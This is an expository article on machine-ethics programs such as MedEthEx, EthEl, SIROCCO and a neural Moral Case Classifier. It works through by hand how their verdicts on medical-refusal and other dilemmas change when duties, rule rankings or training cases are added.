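# How machine-ethics programs change their verdicts when duties, priorities or example cases are added

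## What the systems are and what can be added to them

Machine ethics, which emerged as a field in the mid-2000s, is the study of how to build machines that make ethical decisions. Its researchers have written programs that take a description of a situation, compare the actions open to a person or a robot, and pick the ethically preferable one. Designers supply each program with a list of duties, a set of rules, a ranking of those rules, or a stock of example cases with agreed answers. They can add to this material later, for instance when the program gets a case wrong or cannot decide it. An addition meant to fix one case may also change the program's answers to others, and how much it changes them depends on how the program computes its verdicts.

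### One dilemma, settled in three ways

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a patient with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs against medication. The health-care worker can only accept his refusal or try again to change his mind. Drawing on published work in bioethics and on their own team's ethicist, Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept the refusal because the patient is a competent adult and his decision is fully autonomous.

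They scored each action on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), +2 on beneficence (doing good) and −1 on respect for the patient's autonomy. Accepting scores −2, −2 and +2. The duty differentials measure how much better one action satisfies each duty than the other. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives differentials of −4, −4 and +3.

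A program with fixed rules and a priority order (a ranking that settles which rule prevails when two conflict) decides by the highest-ranked rule that separates the two actions and ignores every rule below it. The worker should try again if nonmaleficence ranks first, and accept if autonomy does. The size of the differentials doesn't matter, so a differential of 1 on the top duty outweighs a differential of 4 on every other duty.

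A program that weighs duties multiplies each differential by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, the sum for accepting is −5, so the verdict is that the worker should try again. A designer could raise the weight on autonomy until the sum turns positive, but the program would then give the wrong answer for a second patient from the same article. He has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. Here the agreed answer is to try again, and the differentials for accepting are −2, −2 and +2. The program gets this case right only if the weight on autonomy is smaller than the other two weights combined. It gets the antibiotic patient right only if the weight on autonomy is more than four thirds of that same total, so no set of positive weights works for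 both. This hand calculation from the published scores supports a general claim by Anderson and colleagues, who rejected linear weights as too crude to capture how duties relate.

The third kind of program learns from training cases, which are dilemmas its designers supply with an agreed verdict. From these it generates a principle, a rule for telling which of two actions is ethically preferable. The principle generated by MedEthEx, the team's medical adviser, is to challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. That yields "accept" for the antibiotic and "try again" for the chemotherapy. Both verdicts are right, but both patients were among the training cases, so this shows only that the principle fits the cases used to produce it.

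### Where the duties come from

The idea that duties can override one another goes back to the British philosopher Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*. Ross rejected two simpler theories because he thought neither matched what people believe on reflection. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to a duty like relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce the most good. Against Kant, Ross argued that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. Against Moore and Rashdall, he argued that if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, most people would still keep it.

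Ross calls the obligation in such cases a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. The promise to the friend still counts after the accident, even though helping the victims outweighs it. His list includes fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and nonmaleficence, and he took nonmaleficence to be more binding than beneficence. He put the list forward "without claiming completeness or finality". Anderson and colleagues count seven duties, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which leaves five, and he was willing to recognise a "new duty" in new circumstances.

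Ross gave no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. In his view, the right act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but no general rules exist for comparing the strength of two duties. He compared this to judging the beauty of a whole poem, which nobody deduces from its separate merits and defects. John Rawls complained that a theory like this is only "half a conception". His own theory of justice ranks its two principles strictly, so that nobody may violate a basic right to bring about a fairer distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross could reply that a strict ranking forbids even a trivial violation of a right that would bring a massive benefit to the worst off. Programmers face the same choice, but they must give the program some procedure for resolving conflicts. Anderson and colleagues add that someone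 who settles conflicts by intuition can rationalise almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the most important.

Medical programs mostly start from a shorter list, the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. These too are prima facie. *Medical ethics*, a BMJ article recommending the approach to doctors, concedes that the principles "do not provide ordered rules". Beauchamp and Childress rely instead on two processes, which Shea (2020) describes in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*. Specification gives a principle more definite content, and balancing determines which of two conflicting principles has more weight. In one of their examples, retold in *Compassionate Principlism*, a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs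 her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether it can wait, and whether a colleague could care for the patient. Shea objects that nobody can specify or balance principles without some theory of what is good for people. In a program like MedEthEx, much of that theory enters through the scores, because whoever scores an outcome −2 rather than −1 has already made part of the judgement.

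Duties can also be ranked instead of balanced. Diego Gracia Guillén puts nonmaleficence and justice on an upper level of public, enforceable duties, and beneficence and autonomy on a lower level tied to people's own plans and values. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies his ranking to a baby at 22 weeks. Invasive treatment is damaging the baby's nervous system, so the duty not to cause useless pain takes priority over the family's wish to do everything.

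When applied by hand to the antibiotic patient, the same ranking gives a result that depends on how nonmaleficence is defined. Anderson and colleagues count a preventable death against nonmaleficence, so the upper level favours trying again. But the summary of the four principles in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* places preventing harm under beneficence and limits nonmaleficence to not inflicting harm. Under that definition, accepting the refusal breaks no upper-level duty. Beneficence and autonomy then conflict on the lower level, and the ranking gives no answer because it doesn't order them.

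### Kinds of addition

The smallest addition is a new case that the existing duties can describe, such as another refusal scored on the same three scales. If the principle already gives the ethicists' answer, it can stay as it is, and Anderson and colleagues would count it as further verified. If not, the program has to revise it. They present this process as a version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which means going back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Such a program is therefore meant to improve through additions.

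Some cases require a new duty. Suppose another patient refuses the antibiotic for the same religious reasons, but his infection could spread to the rest of the ward. The consequences for him are unchanged, so the differentials are again −4, −4 and +3. If ethicists now want the worker to press him, no rule that uses only those three numbers can return both verdicts, because the numbers are the same in both cases. The designer has to add a duty that distinguishes the cases. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* makes the related criticism that a fixed set of four principles risks leaving out other values. Anderson and colleagues planned to add justice to their three duties, but in 2006 they did not yet know whether bioethicists agreed about it enough to train a program.

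A case can also show that a scale is too coarse. A score of −2 covers every severe harm, so losing a foot and dying get the same score. If ethicists treat the two differently, the designer may be able to keep the same duties but needs to add more grades to the scale.

In rule-based programs, the designer can add a rule or change the priority of existing ones. Swapping the priority of two rules adds no moral content, but it can overturn every verdict on which they disagreed. Specification, which makes an existing rule more precise, falls between adding a rule and reordering the rules. For example, narrowing "respect autonomy" to "respect the refusal of a competent adult who understands the risks" keeps the principle but applies it to fewer cases.

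Adding a duty, a priority or an example case is different from changing the situation. Suppose the antibiotic patient refuses because of a false rumour that the drug is unsafe. His decision is no longer fully autonomous, so the differential on autonomy falls from +3 to +2. The verdict changes to trying again, although the principle that MedEthEx learned stays the same.

JEREMY, an earlier program by the same team, makes the distinction easy to see because it is pure arithmetic. It rates the pleasure that each action would bring each person from −2 to +2, multiplies each rating by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for likelihood, and adds up the products. Suppose one action scores 1.6 and the other 0.8. If the user then enters a second person, whom the first action would very likely displease greatly and the second would not affect, the first action drops to 0 and the second wins, although the formula is the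 same. Similarly, a robot that behaves differently after another person walks into the room is applying its old rules to a new situation, so the change in its behavior is not evidence of what a new rule would do.

### What an addition can do

A small set of rules can produce every kind of effect. Suppose a program starts with one rule, "accept a refusal that is fully autonomous". It recommends accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal but has no answer for the cancer patient, whose refusal is not fully autonomous. The designer then considers adding "try again if accepting would lead to avoidable harm". The table shows the results, which were worked out by hand for these invented rules.

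| Addition | Antibiotic patient | Cancer patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | No verdict |
| "Never force a treatment" | Accept | No verdict |
| The harm rule, ranked below the autonomy rule | Accept | Try again |
| The harm rule, ranked above the autonomy rule | Try again | Try again |
| The harm rule, with no ranking | Conflict | Try again |
| Both rules rewritten as absolute bans | Neither action allowed | Try again |

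Adding the rule against forcing treatment changes nothing, because neither action forces treatment. If the harm rule is added below the autonomy rule, it only extends coverage, meaning that the program can now decide a case it could not decide before, and its old verdict stands. If the harm rule is added above the autonomy rule, it also produces a reversal, which is a case where the program prefers a different action than it did before. Adding the harm rule without ranking the two creates a conflict.

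In the last row, the two bans leave the program with no acceptable action. One forbids accepting a refusal that leads to avoidable harm, and the other forbids pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous. Of the results in the table, this is the most difficult for a machine that has to act. Designers of ethical governors, components that check a robot's proposed actions against moral rules and block or replace some of them, have to plan for it.

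Adding a criterion so that a program can settle more cases can also create new problems. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) discusses programs that match donated kidneys to patients. The rule "maximise the number of recipients" often leaves several allocations tied, so the designer needs another criterion. The paper imagines one that favours patients in better general health. This would break ties, but it might disadvantage low-income patients, who are likely to have more illnesses. The designer would then have to revise the criterion and check the results again.

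### Why added premises can undo a conclusion

Logicians have a name for systems in which new information can overturn old conclusions. Take three lines:

1. All birds fly.
2. Tweety is a bird.
3. So Tweety flies.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from every larger set that contains Σ. Line 3 therefore still follows if somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly. Its opposite follows too, because the premises are now inconsistent, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises.

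If line 1 is instead "Birds usually fly", line 3 becomes provisional. A reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin will withdraw line 3 while still believing lines 1 and 2. This kind of reasoning is called non-monotonic, and Ross's promise example works the same way. Until the accident happens, "I promised to meet my friend" supports going, and the statement remains true afterwards.

A non-monotonic system needs a way to choose between defaults that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes several. Under the specificity principle, a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds, because every penguin is a bird. In legal reasoning, the higher-ranked law may prevail, or the later one. A program that followed the "later law" policy would give each new rule priority over the old rules it contradicts, so the order in which designers added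 rules would affect its verdicts.

Even a complete ranking may leave the answer open. Consider three hospital rules, from lowest priority to highest, adapted from a puzzle in the same entry:

- If a patient refuses treatment, notify the physician.
- If a patient refuses treatment, do not raise the matter again.
- If someone has notified the physician, raise the matter again.

Suppose a patient refuses, and the program uses a method that always applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition already holds. It applies the second rule first and decides not to raise the matter. It then notifies the physician, which triggers the third and top-ranked rule, requiring it to raise the matter, but the earlier decision blocks that rule. Some logicians reject this result and argue that the program should both notify the physician and raise the matter, since the top-ranked rule requires it. Others regard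 such a set of rules as incoherent. Under this step-by-step method, a designer who adds the third rule at the top of the list, expecting it to prevail, would find that it does not.

Logicians distinguish two policies for conflicts that no ranking settles. A sceptical reasoner draws neither of the contested conclusions, while a credulous one treats each as permissible and leaves the choice to other considerations. A program that gives medical advice can follow either policy because it can pass a hard decision on to its human user, as Anderson and colleagues point out. A robot working alone has no user to pass the decision to, and doing nothing also has consequences.

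## MedEthEx and EthEl: a medical principle learned from four cases, 2004–2008

### From moral arithmetic to several duties

The team that built MedEthEx started with JEREMY, a program that had only one duty and so could have no conflicts between duties. JEREMY implements Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. If two actions tie, the program presents both as equally correct.

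Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory to have four qualities. It should never classify the same action as both right and wrong, it should give an answer in every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should match the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, JEREMY's theory has only the first three. They give the example of killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. With JEREMY's published numbers, a very likely and very displeasurable death counts −1.6 and a rescue counts +1.6, so killing the one person scores 6.4 and refraining scores −6.4. Users can enter more people or actions, but the input screen has no field for a right not to be killed.

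The team therefore turned to theories with several prima facie duties. As in the utilitarian program, they combined an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level for each duty.

### Learning rules from examples

The team chose inductive logic programming to settle conflicts between the duties. This kind of machine learning produces logical rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The rules are Horn clauses, each with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. In MedEthEx the conclusion is always that the first of two actions "supersedes" the second, meaning it is ethically preferable. Several clauses can lead to this conclusion, and satisfying any one is enough.

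Each condition sets a lower bound on a duty differential. The learner creates a negative training case from each positive one by swapping its two actions. It starts with the most general rule possible, that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the positive cases but also the negative ones. It then adds clauses and tightens bounds until the rule covers every positive case and no negative one, and is therefore complete and consistent with the training cases.

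Anderson and colleagues had reasons for this choice besides their distrust of linear weights. They did not know how the duties relate to one another, for example whether the relation is transitive. They also wanted a form that would let a program check a principle for consistency and let them add background knowledge later.

### Four patients and eighteen possible cases

MedEthEx covers only dilemmas like the antibiotic patient's, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences, and is free of both outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

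On nonmaleficence, a score of −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence measures the patient's quality of life in the same way. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the health-care worker believes that it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. Nobody forces a treatment on the patient in this dilemma, so autonomy never scores −2.

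These scales allow 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm at stake and the loss of quality of life can each be none, some or severe, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. The team trained the program on four of these cases, taking the correct answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist.

Two of the four cases are the antibiotic patient and the cancer patient described earlier. The third patient has a virus that must run its course. He has heard false rumours that a medicine is unsafe and refuses to take it, but it would only ease some of his symptoms. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it because so little is at stake. The fourth patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself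 to being an outcast. The doctor believes that depression is causing his refusal and that surgery could transform his life, so she should try again to persuade him.

The table gives the differentials for the correct action in each case.

| Patient | Correct action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
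| Cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Reversing all three signs of a case gives its negative. The negative of the facial-growth case is (0, −4, 2), which represents the claim that the doctor should accept that patient's refusal.

### The clauses that MedEthEx learned

From these eight examples the program produced four clauses. A bound of −4 is no restriction, since no differential can be lower.

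| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

For the cancer patient, the differentials for trying again are (2, 2, −2). Clause 1 fails because autonomy is below 3, and clause 2 fails because autonomy is below −1. Clause 3 succeeds because nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy is at least −2, so the program recommends trying again. The differentials for accepting are (−2, −2, 2), and no clause succeeds.

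Clause 1 settles the nine cases in which the decision is fully autonomous, always in favour of accepting it. Clause 2 adds two cases in which the decision is not fully autonomous but no harm and at most a modest benefit is at stake. Clause 3 settles the six cases in which a refusal that is not fully autonomous would lead to some or severe harm, and clause 4 adds the facial-growth case. These 18 cases do not contradict one another. Together, the four clauses amount to the principle stated earlier for challenging a refusal.

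In daily use, the health-care worker answers an interface's questions about the patient instead of supplying numbers, and the program uses knowledge taken from ethicists to turn the answers into scores. The verdict can depend on a single answer. If the doctor thought that surgery would improve the facial-growth patient's life somewhat rather than significantly, the patient's differentials would match those of the virus patient, and the program would recommend accepting his refusal.

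### What each patient contributed

Clause 2 has to cover the virus patient, whose differentials are (0, −2, 2), and exclude all four negative cases. The autonomy bound of −1 excludes the negatives of the antibiotic and virus cases, and the nonmaleficence bound of −1 excludes the negative of the cancer case, (−2, −2, 2). That leaves only the negative of the facial-growth case, (0, −4, 2), which the beneficence bound of −3 excludes. Every restricting bound in the four clauses is one step above a value it has to exclude, so the learner always used the loosest bound that would work.

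Anderson and colleagues printed only the final clauses, but we can use this regularity to work out by hand what the program would have learned from three patients instead of four. The results below come from that calculation, which assumes that the program would have followed the same pattern.

| Patient left out | What disappears from the clauses | Changes among the 18 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Clause 1, and the autonomy bounds in clauses 3 and 4 | 7 change from accept to try again |
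| Cancer | Clause 3, and the nonmaleficence bound in clause 2 | 4 change from try again to accept |
| Facial growth | Clause 4, and the beneficence bound in clause 2 | 1 changes from try again to accept |

Leaving out the virus patient has no single result, because several sets of clauses fit the other three patients equally well.

The same table shows the effect of adding a case. A program trained on the other three patients would give the wrong answer for the patient with the facial growth, and adding that patient would reverse only that verdict. Without the antibiotic patient, the program has no basis for treating a fully autonomous refusal differently from a partly autonomous one. Adding him reverses seven verdicts, six of them about patients who were not in the training set.

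Anderson and colleagues treat the 14 cases outside the training set as support for their method, since the principle gives the right answer in all of them. Most of them, however, required very little learning. If an action is right in one case, it should also be right in any case where it does at least as well on every duty, relative to the alternative. The team calls this a commonsense inference. Applied by hand to the four training cases, it settles 12 of the other 14 without any learned bound. The antibiotic case alone settles eight, because it already combines a fully autonomous decision with the greatest possible harm and loss of benefit.

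Only two cases depend on how far the learner extended its clauses. In both, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and could lead to harm, but the treatment would not otherwise improve their quality of life. Clause 3 yields "try again" for both, which agrees with the ethicists. That is a success, but the sample is small and the judgements came from the same sources as the training answers. The team compared its programs with a panel of ethicists only later, when it tested GenEth, a more general successor.

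### Verdicts outside the eighteen cases

Three duties, each with a differential from −4 to +4, give 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, possible combinations. Anderson and colleagues plotted the clauses over all of these combinations and hoped to use the principle in other dilemmas with the same duties. The article does not report how often the clauses contradict each other, but a reader can count the contradictions by hand.

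When the differentials are (1, 0, −2), the first action does slightly better on nonmaleficence and worse on autonomy, and clause 3 makes it preferable. Swapping the two actions gives (−1, 0, 2), which satisfies clause 2, so the second action is preferable as well. Both actions are preferable in 151 of the 729 possible combinations, including the one in which they are equal on every duty. The remaining 578 have a single verdict.

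Some of the contradictions arise in ordinary medicine. Suppose a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would greatly improve his life but also do him some harm. Trying again might then score −1 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, and accepting might score +1, −2 and +1. The differentials for trying again are (−2, 4, −2), which satisfy clause 4, and those for accepting are (2, −4, 2), which satisfy clause 3. None of the 18 cases reveals this problem, because in each one the treatment either helps on both nonmaleficence and beneficence or makes no difference to one of them. The team says that its principle supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence should carry more weight than beneficence. The bounds fit that view, since clause 3 requires a nonmaleficence differential of only 1, while clause 4 requires a beneficence differential of 3. But when the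 two duties favor different actions, the clauses can support both.

Clause 2 can also make an action preferable to one that is better on every duty. Suppose one action scores +1 on all three duties and another scores 0, −2 and 0. The second is worse by 1, 3 and 1, yet these differences fall within the bounds of clause 2, so the clause makes the worse action preferable. It also makes the better action preferable. This cannot occur in the original dilemma, because the autonomy differential is always at least 2 in one direction or the other.

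MedEthEx's response to such a case would depend on its decision procedure. If the procedure tests whether the first action supersedes the second, and stops if it does, MedEthEx would recommend whichever action the user entered first. This would be a serious defect by the team's own standards, since their first requirement was that a theory should not contradict itself.

### Revision by new cases

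Anderson and colleagues anticipated that the clauses would cover too many cases. They call the region covered by clause 2 "somewhat speculative" and argue that it is safe to assume its cases are positive "until we receive evidence to the contrary". If a negative case turns up there, the training module will modify the clause, which they see as in the spirit of reflective equilibrium.

The contradiction at (1, 0, −2) is a good test of this defence. Suppose ethicists decide that the first action is right. The negative of this case, (−1, 0, 2), lies inside clause 2, so the learner would have to raise that clause's nonmaleficence bound from −1 to 0. By a hand count, this keeps all 18 original verdicts and reduces the contradictory combinations from 151 to 103. If the ethicists choose the second action instead, clause 3 needs a nonmaleficence bound of 2, which also keeps the 18 verdicts but leaves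 129 contradictions. A single well-chosen case can therefore remove many contradictions without changing the verdicts the program already gets right.

But until somebody finds the case, a user who meets one of these combinations gets an answer with no sign that the opposite answer was equally available. MedEthEx also treats the ethicists' verdicts as fixed and revises only the clauses to fit them. In Rawls's method, by contrast, a person may give up a judgement about a case because it conflicts with a principle that seems right on reflection. If two ethicists supplied opposite verdicts on the same differentials, no set of clauses could be both complete and consistent with the training cases, so the team used only dilemmas on which it believed experts agreed.

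### The argument against weights

The hand calculation given earlier showed that no positive weights on the three duties produce the right answers for both the antibiotic patient and the cancer patient. Negative weights do not help once the other two patients are included. Call the weights *n*, *b* and *a*, for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The four correct verdicts require:

- antibiotic: 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*)
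- virus: *a* > *b*
- cancer: *n* + *b* > *a*
- facial growth: 2*b* > *a*

The antibiotic and cancer conditions together give 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative. But the virus and facial-growth conditions give 2*a* > *a*, so *a* must be positive. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so on the published scores Anderson and colleagues are right that a linear sum is not expressive enough.

Their conclusion depends on the scale, however. Accepting a fully autonomous decision scores only one point more than accepting a partly autonomous one, although the ethicists judge full autonomy decisive. If the designer scores it +8 instead of +2, the autonomy differential for accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal rises from 3 to 9. With weights of 4, 2 and 3 on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the sum for accepting is −16 − 8 + 27, or +3. The same weights give +2 for accepting the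 virus patient's refusal, −6 for the cancer patient and −2 for the facial growth. They also give the right answer in the other 14 cases.

This weighted version was built by hand, and a designer who already knew the answers could always stretch the scale to fit them. The learner found its bounds without such help. Weights do have one advantage over the four clauses. Swapping the actions reverses the sign of the sum, so a weighted program can report a tie but can never prefer each action to the other.

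### From medical advice to medication reminders

*ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) presents an eldercare system that acts on the principle instead of giving advice. EthEl reminds a patient to take medication and, if the patient ignores the reminder, decides whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The team did not train it on new cases, arguing that the dilemma involves the same three duties and that notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again.

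The overseer enters the time for the medication, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit expected and how many hours before the patient would lose it. EthEl calculates the scores from these figures. As the hours pass, reminding or notifying scores higher and doing nothing scores lower, until the differentials satisfy the principle.

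In an example worked out by hand from the four clauses, the scores change at a steady rate and missing a drug would cause severe harm after four hours. The nonmaleficence differential for notifying reaches 1 after one hour, and clause 3 then makes notifying preferable. If the drug would prevent only moderate harm, this takes two hours. If it would prevent no harm but bring a large benefit, EthEl waits three hours, until the beneficence differential reaches 3. For a modest benefit, it never notifies anyone. The contradiction at (1, 0, −2) occurs only at the moment when the nonmaleficence differential is exactly 1, after which only clause 3 applies.

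All of this assumes that the patient's choice is not fully autonomous. If it were, clause 1 would favour doing nothing, however great the harm. EthEl therefore needs a way to score the autonomy of a person who ignores a reminder, but the published list of inputs does not include autonomy.

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a principle without this condition. It says that a health-care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The article is for a popular magazine, and the sentence may be shorthand. Taken literally, it reverses seven of the 18 MedEthEx verdicts, including the one on the antibiotic patient. Leaving his case out of the training set changes the same seven verdicts.

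For the demonstration, the team programmed the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find and walk to a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient, and email the overseer when necessary. Anderson and Anderson believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. The demonstration showed that a learned principle could control a physical machine, though the robot could choose among only a few options. The article doesn't show whether patients were better off, since it gives no results from a trial with patients or from a comparison with a robot that issued reminders on a fixed timetable. Michael Anderson called the Nao work preliminary to GenEth in a statement on *EthEl*, a page by Franz Inc., the software company whose programming language the team used.

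The choice of scores matters as much for the robot as for the adviser. Slides published by Internet2 (2017) on a later eldercare robot from the same researchers include a table that lists autonomy scores of −2 for notifying the overseer and −1 for warning the patient. If EthEl had used −2 for notifying and kept +1 for doing nothing, the autonomy differential for doing nothing would have been 3. Clause 1 would then have applied every time, and the robot would never have contacted anyone.

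### The plan to add justice

Despite the team's plan of 2006, Nao's principle in 2010 still used the original three duties. The same article opens with a robot that gives one resident the television remote because the other watched her favourite programme the day before, but Anderson and Anderson describe this scene as theoretical. The 2017 slides list seven duties:

- honouring commitments
- staying ready for use
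- minimising harm
- doing good
- minimising non-interaction
- respecting autonomy
- preventing immobility

Justice is not on the list, so the team appears not to have carried out its plan in either robot.

Working through the training cases by hand shows that adding the duty of justice alone would not have changed MedEthEx's verdicts. All four training patients would score 0 on justice for both actions, so nothing would lead the learner to set a bound on it. The duty would affect verdicts only once a training case involved it.

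Ethicists might agree that the health-care worker should try again with the patient whose untreated infection could spread to the ward. Trying again scores +2 on justice to the other patients and accepting scores −2, a differential of 4. The other three differentials stay the same. Clause 1 would need a justice bound of −3 to stop it from favouring acceptance here, and the program would need a fifth clause for the new verdict. Following its usual pattern, the learner would require a justice differential of at least 1, the loosest bound that excludes the old negative cases, and set no condition on any other duty.

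The 18 original verdicts would stay the same, because justice plays no part in them. But any action with even a slight advantage on justice would now be preferable, however bad it was for the patient. If the risk to the ward were smaller, with a justice differential of 2, clause 5 would favour trying again and clause 1 would still favour accepting. The ethicists would have to supply at least one more case for the program to learn how large a risk to others justifies pressing a patient who has made up his own mind.

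## Programs that learned from cases without stating a principle, 2003–2013

MedEthEx turned its four training cases into clauses that anyone can read and check. Two other projects from the same decade also started from decided cases but produced no explicit principle. SIROCCO, by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, finds old cases that may help with a new one and leaves the decision to its user. The Moral Case Classifier, by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, gives verdicts, but what it has learned is spread over hundreds of connection strengths in a small neural network.

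### Finding precedents for engineers

McLaren and Ashley (1999) designed SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) to help engineers and students analyse a new ethics case by retrieving decided cases and the code provisions that applied to them.

The program stops there because, according to McLaren's *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), the principles in a professional code are too abstract to apply by deduction. Suppose an engineer inspecting a client's heating notices a crack in a supporting wall, and the client tells her to keep quiet. She cannot tell from a duty to protect the public whether this crack is serious enough to report. But experts explaining a decision often link a principle to specific facts, and McLaren treats these links as an extensional definition, one built from instances instead of a general list of conditions.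 *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) likewise argues that first-order logic is unsuitable for ethical reasoning because abstract principles are hard to apply formally. MedEthEx does apply its clauses by deduction, but only after a person's answers about the patient have been converted into scores.

A SIROCCO user describes the new case in a limited formal language, and the program searches for similar stored cases. If an earlier opinion linked "client tells engineer to conceal a danger" to the provision on public safety, the program could suggest that provision for the cracked wall, even if the two written accounts share few words.

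McLaren tested whether the experts' links help to predict which principles and past cases are relevant. He compared SIROCCO with a version that ignored the links (an ablation experiment) and with a program that searches the full text of cases. SIROCCO did better than both. This is good evidence that the links improve retrieval, but the experiments did not measure whether engineers make better decisions with the program's help.

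The result also depends on how people describe a case. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to encourage consistent descriptions and tested how much small variations in the descriptions affected the first stage of retrieval.

### What more precedents could change

Engineering ethics has many decided cases to draw on. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States created a Board of Ethical Review in 1954, and its collection now holds more than 650 opinions.

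Given the design of a program like SIROCCO, a new opinion might link a provision to facts that no earlier opinion mentioned, so the program could suggest a provision it would have missed before. The new opinion might also push an older one so far down the list that the user never reads it. This is the most harm an addition can do, because SIROCCO gives no verdicts that could be reversed.

Contradictory opinions are less of a problem for SIROCCO than for MedEthEx, because SIROCCO does not have to fit one set of clauses to them. It could store both opinions and show them to the engineer, but it would not decide between them, however large its case base became. It also would not rank public safety against a client's confidentiality if it retrieved provisions on both.

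Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, returns to the same task with ProEthica, a system that uses language models to break published opinions into nine components, such as roles, obligations and the order of events. ProEthica was better at retrieving the precedents that expert boards had cited than a method that compared the opinions' sections using embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers. Structured descriptions therefore still had an advantage over a much more modern kind of text search. Evaluators with engineering training found each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting a case helpful. The system leaves the deliberation to people.

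### A network of 57 units

The Moral Case Classifier labels acts of killing and allowing to die as permissible or impermissible. It is meant to help explain how people reason about ethics. *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) distinguishes this aim from the practical one of building ethically sensitive machines.

In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. In 2013, Guarini described a version with six possible motives, including revenge, and eight possible consequences, including the suffering of many innocent people.

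The network reads a case one phrase at a time. Each phrase is a pattern of values across eight input units, which pass signals to 24 hidden units. The network copies the hidden units' values to 24 context units, which feed them back when the next phrase arrives, serving as a working memory. A single output unit gives the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. By a hand count, the network has 792 adjustable connections: 192 from the input units, 576 from the context units and 24 to the output unit.

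Guarini used two methods to train such networks. In straight training, the target stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network also learns to classify the case while still receiving it. The table illustrates the difference with an invented case and invented labels.

| Phrase received | Target in straight training | Target in subcase training |
|---|---|---|
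| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | 0 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| many innocents suffer | −1 | −1 |

Subcase training worked for some networks that could not learn through straight training. Where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster. One likely reason is that it gets more examples from the same cases. The case in the table supplies two verdicts instead of one, and the second helps the network learn what difference the last phrase makes.

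### Killing to escape a burden

The 2013 version had 59 training cases and 267 testing cases. Some of these cases resemble a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, then abortion is also permissible in a pregnancy resulting from rape. Some readers object that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills the fetus.

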